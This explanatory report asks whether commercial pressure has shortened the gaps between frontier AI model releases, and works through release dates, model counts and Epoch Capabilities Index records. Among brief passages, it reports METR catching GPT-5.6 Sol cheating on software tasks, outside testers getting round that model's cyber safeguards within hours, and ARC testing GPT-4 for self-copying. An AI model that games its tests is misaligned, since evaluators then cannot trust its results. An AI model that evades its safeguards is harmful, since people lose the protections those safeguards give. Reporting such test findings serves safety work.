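# Does commercial pressure speed up frontier AI releases, and how can a change of pace be measured?

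## What is the claim, and what happens between training a model and releasing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, which run ChatGPT, and the Claude models from its rival Anthropic. Both companies replace their models often. Critics say this is because the companies employ fewer people on safety and put more effort into competitive marketing, so they release sooner. Competitive marketing means choosing launch dates, version names and published scores to draw attention away from rivals.

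That explanation combines a descriptive claim, that the pace of releases has risen, with a causal claim, that commercial pressure has made the pace faster than it would otherwise be. Commercial pressure here means the customers, revenue or investment that a company expects to lose by releasing later than its rivals. Either claim could be true without the other. Releases might speed up because chips got cheaper or training methods improved, even in a market with no rivalry. Or pressure might lead companies to release models earlier without the pace rising, because something else, such as heavier testing or scarce computing power, delays releases by about as much. Release dates can therefore go a long way towards settling the descriptive claim, but they can't settle the causal one alone, because it depends on when models would have come out without the pressure, which nobody observes.

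AI companies, as well as outside critics, have taken seriously the idea that competition and marketing affect the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed "racing dynamics" as a concern because a race might lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the details of GPT-4's launch would affect racing dynamics. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicised the model more quietly than it had publicised GPT-3. OpenAI called the method experimental, and the forecasts concerned the effect of one launch on the whole field, not the effect of rivals on OpenAI's own schedule.

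Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, makes a more specific version of the claim. It says that after GPT-4, companies released new models almost as soon as they had trained them, as competitors scrambled to keep up. The article gives no training dates to support this. The claim is about how long a trained model waits before public release, which could change without research speeding up.

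### From plan to release

The company first decides on the size of the model, the data and the computing budget. The next step is pretraining, the long first run in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Some safety work happens before this run. For example, OpenAI filtered GPT-4's training data to reduce the amount of erotic text.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. For GPT-4, people wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked several of its outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as the reward signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Newer models also go through reinforcement learning that teaches them to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system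 card is the document on risks and tests that a developer publishes with a model. A company can repeat post-training on the same pretrained base, so a new version number does not necessarily mean a new pretraining run.

Testing covers both what the model can do and what harm it might cause. Much of the testing for harm is red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to find its flaws. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers before deployments since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). More than 50 outside experts helped to examine GPT-4. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a test to estimate how often the model would break the rules in real use. It took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who had allowed this, had GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to each, and labeled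 the results automatically.

Developers then fix the problems that testers find. Some fixes change the model itself. OpenAI used red teamers' prompts in GPT-4's post-training to teach it which requests to refuse. Other fixes sit outside the model, such as filters that stop a harmful answer while the model is producing it. Fixes need testing too, so the two steps repeat until somebody makes the release decision. That decision may depend on a release gate, a condition that a model must meet first. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. It treated the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added corresponding safeguards.

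After that, the company may open a restricted preview for chosen partners or go straight to general release. Testing continues after either step. For example, OpenAI planned to run automated red teaming on GPT-5.6 continuously while customers were using it.

Much of this work can run in parallel. OpenAI built automated safety tests for GPT-4 partly to compare checkpoints, the saved copies of a model partway through training, so some testing overlapped with training. It also continued human red teaming of GPT-5.6 during the preview. Other steps must happen in order, because post-training starts from a pretrained model, developers can't fix a problem until they find it, and the last check has to be run on the final version. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible release date. Shortening a task outside that path doesn't move the date, so cutting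 safety testing allows an earlier release only if that testing is on the path.

The amount of work in a step is also a poor guide to how many days it takes. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in units of Nvidia's older A100 processor, on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. With 10,000 such chips running in parallel (an invented number, for illustration), that work would take about 70 hours.

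Overlapping testing with development saves calendar time, but the results may then apply to a version that differs from the one released. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to several versions of GPT-4, and ARC found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. ARC did not test the version that OpenAI released, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of these abilities would need experiments on the final model, with ARC free to train it further for the task.

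Outsiders see very little of this sequence. They can date a public preview, a general release and the publication of a system card, but they can date the end of pretraining only if the company discloses it. OpenAI disclosed it for GPT-4, but its account of GPT-5.6's training contains no dates. Outsiders usually learn the length of the safety testing window, the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release, only if testers or company staff choose to share it. The day executives decided to release the model is even harder to establish.

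### What "faster" can mean

When people say "AI companies are moving faster", they can mean at least three things: how quickly the companies develop better models, how soon they release a model after finishing it, or how many products they launch. Commercial pressure could change any one of these without changing the others.

Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and releases each one seven months later, so customers get a new model every six months. If a rival appears and the company cuts the wait to three months, the next model comes out only two months after the last, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The gaps then return to six months, because the researchers still finish a model every six months. Each cut to the wait shortens only one gap, and the wait can't fall below zero, so a company can't keep shortening the gaps this way for years. If gaps keep shrinking for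 long, the cause must be faster research or more releases from the same research.

The time between training a model and releasing it depends on the company's choices as well as on engineering. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a clear example from April 2026, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public while Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a model with similar or slightly greater cyberattack capability. Anyone judging research speed from public releases alone would have thought Anthropic was further behind than it was.

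Product counts are even easier to change. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the names stand for lasting tiers that can advance "on their own cadence". The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a large table of models with their release dates and scores, lists the three separately, all with the same date. If OpenAI had released them on three different days over the summer, a count of launch days would have tripled with no change in the research behind them.

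### Which date counts

Here, "release" means the date when outside customers can first use a model, and a restricted preview gets a separate date. This definition is a convention, and choosing a different one can make a large difference, as with two OpenAI models.

OpenAI states in the GPT-4 report that the model "finished training in August of 2022". It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, six and a half to seven and a half months later, depending on the day in August. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI had a finished product for more than half a year with no competitor forcing a release. It would also mean that GPT-4 existed before ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022 on the older GPT-3.5. Ranking the two products by training date would then give the opposite order from ranking them by release date.

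But August was almost certainly the end of pretraining only. OpenAI says in the same report that reinforcement learning after pretraining was its main way of shaping the launch version, and Fortune (2023) described six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. OpenAI also said in its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that it had spent six months aligning the model. (A web page that tracks the model's history, *GPT 4*, quotes OpenAI as having spent "eight months" on safety research before launch, where the report has six.) OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. So a finished GPT-4 waited somewhere between four days and about seven months for release, and the documents don't narrow that range much. This uncertainty is a problem for the claim that later models came out sooner after training,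 because GPT-4 is its baseline. If GPT-4 sat idle for seven months, later companies look rushed, but if OpenAI was still building the product for most of that time, they may just have become quicker at post-training.

GPT-5.6 raises a different problem because it has two possible release dates. OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, delayed the wider launch at the US government's request, and released the models to everyone on 9 July. Epoch AI uses the July date and lists GPT-5.5 as released on 23 April, so the release interval, the number of days between two successive releases, is 77 days. That is a fifth longer than the 64 days the preview date would give. A researcher who used preview dates for some models and release dates for others could produce a false trend.

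The choice of date also determines whether the safety testing window includes the 13 days between the preview and general release, when OpenAI planned more testing. Before general release, the UK's AI Security Institute found ways round the model's cyber safeguards "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public got access.

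A release can also be reversed. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026, suspended it for all users after a government directive of 12 June, and restored it on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Epoch AI dates the release to 9 June, which is correct under the convention used here, though nobody outside the company could use the model for most of the following three weeks.

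### Measuring how much better a model is

A company that releases models twice as often, in steps half as large, is not improving them any faster. Measuring pace therefore requires a measure of capability as well as release dates. Three kinds of capability measure appear throughout this subject.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, which consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Any successor can therefore gain at most 13.6 points, however much better it is. This effect, called saturation, makes progress look slower as scores approach the ceiling. Benchmarks can also leak, which means that their questions appear in a model's training text. OpenAI estimated that a quarter of HumanEval, a programming test, had leaked, but this made little difference to GPT-4's score,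 which was 67.0% on the whole test and about 65.6% on the part that had not leaked.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses statistics to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is from all the results together. This puts old and new models on the same scale, even if the tests that once challenged the old ones are now too easy to be worth running. The points have no natural unit. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error for either, which suggests that those two models fix the scale. If so, 20 points is defined as the difference between them. Other scores are estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 161, with a 90% interval from roughly 159 to 164, so a one-point lead over another model may not reflect a real difference in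 capability.

A time horizon expresses a model's capability in terms that people outside the field can understand. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series. Obsolete gives METR's figure for GPT-5 as two hours and seventeen minutes, which means that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a person about that long. It does not mean that the model worked for two hours, or that it could replace a programmer for a morning. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated as passes or failures, and this choice matters more the more a model cheats. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other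 public model it had tested in the same setting.

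## Have the gaps between releases become shorter?

Once a convention for dates is set, calculating the gaps is simple, but choosing which releases to include is harder. People commonly count every model, one company's flagship models, whole-number generations such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, or record-setting models, which score above every earlier model on a chosen scale. Most of these counts show shorter gaps than in 2023. Their trends since 2024 differ, and the gaps between record-setting models have hardly changed since early 2025.

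### Every release

The broadest count uses the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, a list of public language models from ten companies on Mehmet Baykar's website. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that software compiled from web sources, counts 21 releases on that list in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days to 6.6 and then to 4.3. In the first seven months of 2026, 55 more models came out, a rate of about 94 a year. The annual count grew by roughly 160% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, and at that rate would grow by about 12% in 2026.

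These are the gaps between consecutive releases from all ten companies combined, so they shrink when a company joins the field, even if nobody else changes pace. The earliest models that Epoch AI lists from Mistral AI and DeepSeek date from September and November 2023. Those two companies account for 53 of the 223 releases on the tracker since 2018, but could add only a few months of releases to the 2023 total. The 84 releases in 2025 average one every four days across the ten companies, but only one about every six weeks per company.

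The choice of companies matters just as much. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, compared with NDTV's own estimate of 10 to 12 from the main American companies. The ten companies on the tracker had averaged about eight a month combined.

Counting each model in a product family separately inflates the total further. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, counts 44 models from four American companies in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. OpenAI's 14 include three versions of GPT-5.6, three of GPT-6 and several cheaper models. Counting only the top model of each numbered version reduces OpenAI's total to seven.

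The same article counts 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, or one every three and a half days. The other 32 came out at an average of one every nine days. That looks like a sudden acceleration, but the six weeks end on the last day of an unusually busy fortnight. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models between 9 and 18 November:

| Date | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
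| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

Even here the number of models is debatable. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, so it has no general release date under the convention used here. The release date of Google's first Gemini 4 model, Argon, is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* says Google introduced Argon on 1 October, but Amar Ujala includes it in a window that began on 7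 October.

A count of every release reasonably measures how often customers are offered a new product, but it is a poor measure of how fast any one company works.

### Flagship models of one company

Looking at a single company removes the effect of new entrants. The investment firm ARK, which stands to gain if people believe AI progress is accelerating, reports that the median gap between OpenAI model releases fell from 170.5 days in 2023 to 84.5 in 2024, 58 in 2025 and 49 in 2026.

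Public dates reproduce two of these figures exactly. OpenAI released GPT-4 104 days after ChatGPT and announced GPT-4 Turbo 237 days after GPT-4. The midpoint of those gaps is 170.5 days. If ARK used them, its starting figure is the average of only two gaps, one more than twice as long as the other. The 2026 figure equals 49 days, the median of the three gaps between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (56, 28 and 49 days). The later gaps were longer: 77 days to GPT-5.6, 56 to GPT-6 Astra and 75 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Including them raises the 2026 median to 56 days, almost the same as ARK's 58 for 2025. By this measure, OpenAI sped up a great deal between 2023 and 2025 and has not clearly sped up since.

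SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compares five companies. It was a response to the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were shipping faster because AI was helping to build AI. SwiftAlerts counted "major" releases from the start of 2023 to June 2026 and found 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. It then counted each company's releases over the latest four quarters:

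| Company | Releases in the year to June 2026 | Trend, according to SwiftAlerts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | roughly tripled since 2023 |
| OpenAI | 5 | more than doubled |
| Google | 4 | flat until a burst in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | steady |
| Meta | 0 | in decline |

SwiftAlerts's count of zero for Meta should be at least one. It says that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, ten weeks before the article. Muse Spark didn't set a record, but neither did Llama 4, which SwiftAlerts counted. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the larger Llama 4 model was more than 11 points behind the record when it came out, and Muse Spark was 6 points behind. SwiftAlerts also counted DeepSeek's V4, which scores lower than Muse Spark. This correction doesn't show that Meta had sped up by June, but Meta had updated Muse Spark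 twice by early August, and Amar Ujala had counted seven Meta models for the year by mid-November.

A second difficulty with the SwiftAlerts rule is that it excludes "point releases", yet its examples of major releases include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. SwiftAlerts concedes that reasonable people would draw the line differently.

A stricter rule leaves less to judgement: count a model only if it scores above every earlier model from the same company on the ECI, and treat models released on the same day as one. Applying that to the dates and scores in Epoch AI's table, which runs to August 2026, and adding GPT-6 Astra gives these median gaps:

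| Company | Gaps ending in 2024 | Gaps ending in 2025 | Gaps ending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 124 days (3 gaps) | 75 days (5) | 56 days (4) |
| OpenAI | 85 days (5) | 61 days (5) | 53 days (4) |
| Google | 133 days (3) | 68 days (4) | 134 days (2) |

This broadly supports SwiftAlerts. Anthropic's gaps shortened most clearly, from about four months to about two. OpenAI's shortened less, and its four gaps in 2026 include one of 133 days, the longest since the gap after GPT-4. Google's shortened and then lengthened, but its 2026 figure is based on only two gaps. The autumn's Gemini 4 models would lower that figure if they beat Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each cell has so few gaps that a single delay can change the pattern.

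Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea across 20 benchmarks in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. They measured how often each company beats its own best score to set a realistic reporting delay for a simulation of the AI market. For each company and benchmark, they averaged the months between the dates on which the best score rose. The table gives the results across benchmarks for five companies.

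| Company | Median months between new best scores | Mean months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 |

OpenAI is the fastest company by the median and the second slowest by the mean, because on some benchmarks it went a very long time between improvements. The figures measure the time between improvements on benchmarks, not between releases. A model that doesn't beat its company's best score on a benchmark isn't counted there, and a company whose models aren't tested on a benchmark appears not to improve. Dave and colleagues note that this partly explains Meta's slow figure, since Meta appears on only 9 of the 20 benchmarks. Most importantly, they pool results from 2023 to 2026 into one number per company, so the table can show who improves more often but not whether any company has become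 faster.

### Whole-number generations

The gaps between OpenAI's GPT generations have shortened the most sharply. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, then released GPT-4 after 1,020 days and GPT-5 after another 877. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after a gap of 392 days, less than half the previous one.

The first number mixes two kinds of date, a paper's publication and a model's release. OpenAI at first let customers use GPT-3 only by invitation, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. If we count from then, the gap to GPT-4 is about 16 months and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is nearly twice as long, so the gaps lengthen and then shorten instead of shortening steadily. GPT-6 Astra's date is also slightly early, because the rollout began with a limited set of customers, but correcting it would add at most a few days.

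The gaps between releases have not shrunk as sharply at other companies. Each date below is that of the first model in its generation with a score from Epoch AI, except for Gemini 4, where it is the date of Argon's introduction.

| Company | Generations | Successive gaps in days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 | 1,020, 877, 392 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3, Claude 4, Claude 5 | 233, 448, 383 |
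| Google | Gemini 1, Gemini 2, Gemini 3, Gemini 4 | 364, 342, 317 |

Anthropic took longer to get from Claude 3 to Claude 4 than from Claude 2 to Claude 3, and its latest gap is still much longer than its first. Google has consistently released a new generation about once a year. If Argon's early access was too restricted to count as a release, so that Gemini 4 began with Carbon on 10 November, Google's last gap becomes 357 days and the small downward trend in its gaps disappears.

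Generations are a weak measure in any case because the company chooses the version number. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering, under a separate naming scheme. If it had called o1 "GPT-5", the gap after GPT-4 would have been 644 days instead of 877. After GPT-5, it released versions 5.1 through 5.6 before calling the next model GPT-6. The three companies' latest gaps are similar, however, at between 10 and 13 months.

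### Record-setting models

Counting only record-setting models removes the naming problem and most of the minor products, but the answer then depends on the scale used to measure records. The table lists every model that set a record on the ECI from GPT-4 onwards, using the release dates in Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026. The one exception is the last entry, GPT-6 Astra, which comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that the model went to the top of the index.

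| Model | Release | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
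| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 86 |

A natural comparison is between the records of 2024 and those since the spring of 2025. From Claude 3 Opus to o1 there are five gaps, which average 58 days. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 there are ten, which average 44. That is a fall of about a quarter. (Epoch AI's time-at-the-top figures imply 25 March for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 31 March, but the average still rounds to 44.)

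This comparison leaves out the 104-day gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longest since GPT-4 lost its record, because it falls between the two periods. Adding it to the earlier period makes the fall in the average gap steeper, from 66 days to 44. Adding it to the later period makes the fall shallower, from 58 days to 49, and including GPT-6 Astra as well raises the later average to 52. Starting the earlier period at GPT-4 makes the fall steeper, because it adds a single gap of 352 days that raises the 2024 average to 107. The same dates can therefore be used to show that gaps halved or that they barely changed.

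The median gap was 40 days over the period from Claude 3 Opus to o1 and 48 days from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Fable 5, so by this measure the gaps became longer. In 2024, three records came in quick succession before two long waits, which raised the average of those five gaps above their median. Grouped by the calendar year in which they ended, the gaps averaged 51 days in 2025 and 53 in 2026. These figures show no sign of a continuing acceleration, though they don't establish whether differences of this size could arise by chance.

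The list of records can change because Epoch AI recalculates all scores as it adds benchmarks and models. Claude Fable 5 sets a record in the September edition, with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but falls just short in the earlier summer edition, with 161.0 against 161.3. If Fable 5 did not set a record, 133 days passed between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, a longer wait between records than any since GPT-4.

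Another scale gives a very different history. Keenable also used an index from the website Temperature2, on which 27 models have taken the lead. The average of the latest five gaps was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026. The same calculation on the ECI dates gives 58, 48 and 41 days. From 2024 to 2025, the Temperature2 average fell by nearly 90% and the ECI average by less than a fifth. In 2026, the Temperature2 average rose while the ECI average kept falling.

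The autumn releases show how quickly the lead can change on another scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place, with 65 points. But Fable 5.2 came out a day before Carbon, so a count that orders models by release date would give Carbon no time in the lead. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, announced Neon on 18 November as the newest Gemini. It would not count as a new leader either, because Google claimed third place for it, with 61 points, according to the Free Press Journal. If Fable 5.2 also beat GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, it would end a gap of 67 days, again longer than the 2025 average.

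### Time at the top

Epoch AI used the same list to measure how long each model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

The time models spent in first place fell sharply in a single drop after GPT-4. The next three leaders, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, held first place for 40, 34 and 38 days, all less than the seven-week median. The longest leads since GPT-4 came later, between June 2024 and March 2025.

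Epoch AI also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader, and warns that some leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, both well within the margin of error. Ignoring improvements of under half a point would give o3 a lead of 113 days and GPT-5 a lead of 103 days. It would also extend GPT-4's lead to 392 days, because Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points.

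The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that the result may have come about because GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or because competition became much fiercer. Fiercer competition would not by itself show that companies are releasing models faster, because more competitors shorten the time at the top even if no company speeds up.

Suppose a single company releases a better model every 180 days, so each model leads for 180 days. Three equally capable companies then join it, each also releasing every 180 days, with all the launches evenly spaced. If capability across the field rises steadily, each new model beats the one before, whoever made it. The lead then changes every 45 days, close to Epoch AI's median, although each company still releases every 180 days. A fall in the time a model leads, from a year to seven weeks, could therefore come entirely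 from rivals catching up.

The record list doesn't quite fit that story, because OpenAI's models led for 668 of the 917 days between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-6 Astra. The top model changed 17 times in that period, and in eight of those cases OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led without interruption for 200 days from o1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 216 days from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro and 180 days from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. The seven-week median therefore mixes changes of company with OpenAI's replacements of its own best model. Rivals overtook OpenAI only once or twice a year, and each time OpenAI regained the lead with its next record. OpenAI replaced its own best model more often from mid-2025, and only the gaps between its own successive records reflect one company's release intervals.

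## Are the steps between models smaller, or is capability rising faster?

Release intervals are only half of iteration pace. The other half is the capability jump, the difference in score between a model and the one before it. Dividing the jump by the interval gives the capability rate:

capability rate = capability jump ÷ release interval

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each scores 6 points above the last. Its capability rate is 12 points a year. If the company's pace then changes, the change could take any of these forms:

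| Case | Gap | Step | Capability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 months | 6 points | 12 points a year |
| Shorter gaps, smaller steps | 3 months | 3 points | 12 points a year |
| Shorter gaps, equal steps | 3 months | 6 points | 24 points a year |
| Equal gaps, larger steps | 6 months | 12 points | 24 points a year |

When releases come more often, a count of them doesn't show whether the steps between models have shrunk or stayed the same size. If the steps get larger while the gaps between releases stay the same, the count doesn't change at all. This matters for the argument about commercial pressure because a company can divide its progress into smaller steps just by deciding to release more often, but it can't keep capability rising faster for long without better methods, more computing power or more researchers. Hurrying a launch can't replace these, though pressure from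 rivals might lead investors to pay for them.

### Record-setting models

In the 1 September 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the record score rose 16.2 points in the 292 days from Claude 3 Opus to o1, or 20 points a year. That rise came in five steps averaging 3.2 points. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the record rose 17.9 points in 435 days, or 15 points a year, in ten steps averaging 1.8 points. The average time between records fell by a quarter, but the average step shrank by nearly half, so the record rose a quarter more slowly.

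The fall in the average step depends almost entirely on two models, so it is not clear evidence that companies are releasing more often and achieving less. o1-mini and o1, the first models on the list that reason at length before answering, contributed 12.7 of the 16.2 points gained in the earlier period. The other three steps in that period were between 1.1 and 1.2 points each. The median step, by contrast, rose from 1.2 points to 2.2.

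Moving the endpoints has an equally large effect:

| From | To | Days | Points gained | Average step | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | o1 | 292 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4 | o1 | 644 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 396 | 18.1 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 435 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
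| o1 | Claude Fable 5 | 539 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 13.4 |

Starting at GPT-4 instead of Claude 3 Opus adds almost a year to the earlier period but only 0.3 points to its gain. The earlier rate drops to 9.3 points a year, so the later period looks 60% faster instead of a quarter slower. Ending the earlier period at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before the reasoning models, also makes the later period look faster.

Among more recent records, a single model can change which case the data fit. The seven records of 2025 came 51 days apart on average, in steps of 1.8 points. The first four of 2026, up to Claude Fable 5, came 45 days apart in steps of 1.9 points, which is close to the case of shorter gaps and equal steps. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra gives it a score of 167. If that score is on the same scale, including it changes the 2026 averages to 53 days and 2.4 points, so the gaps are about the same as in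 2025 and the steps are larger. The capability rate rises either way, from 12.6 points a year in 2025 to 15.0 without GPT-6 Astra or 16.4 with it.

### Generations of GPT

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose 23.8 points in 877 days, or 10 a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose about 17 points in 392 days, or 16 a year. The later step was smaller but took less than half as long. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier rate could have been from about 8 to 12 points a year, which is still below the later rate.

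The September edition of the ECI starts in 2023, so it can't measure the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI compared that step with the next one using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller, but it took 877 days rather than 1,020. The horizon therefore doubled at almost the same rate in both periods, about every 197 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 189 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

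Epoch AI also compared the two steps on ordinary benchmarks, using a method it calls naive. Most tests on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level were close to their ceiling before GPT-5 came out. For example, o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU. Epoch AI therefore used different tests for each step, choosing ones that were popular at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both made large gains, partly because tests that the earlier model fails leave the most room for improvement.

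GPT-5 nevertheless disappointed many people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to more frequent releases rather than slower progress. The ECI scores support that explanation. GPT-5 beat o3-pro, which OpenAI had released 58 days earlier, by 2.5 points, about a tenth of the total gain since GPT-4. GPT-4, which made a much bigger impression on arrival, beat the previous record holder, GPT-3.5, by about 7 points in an older edition of the index that goes back before 2023. Customers compare a new model with the best one they already have, and by August 2025 they had received most of the improvement over GPT-4 through earlier releases.

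Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* gives the same explanation for why progress had felt slow, but also predicted that benchmark scores would rise "a bit more slowly" from then on. The record ECI score has since risen faster, at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, compared with 11.5 from o1 to GPT-5.

### Fitting curves to the whole record

Fitting a line or curve to all the record-setting models and looking for a change in slope is better than comparing two endpoints, because it also uses the models in between. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* did this with 17 record-setting models up to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times,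 so its direction is clear but its size is quite uncertain.

The interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after that interval ended, which seems to count against the idea that they caused the acceleration. However, the early break date may be a side effect of the method. Because the two lines must meet, the fit can only represent a sudden jump as a steeper line that begins before the jump happened.

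Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction and tested the question much more thoroughly. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
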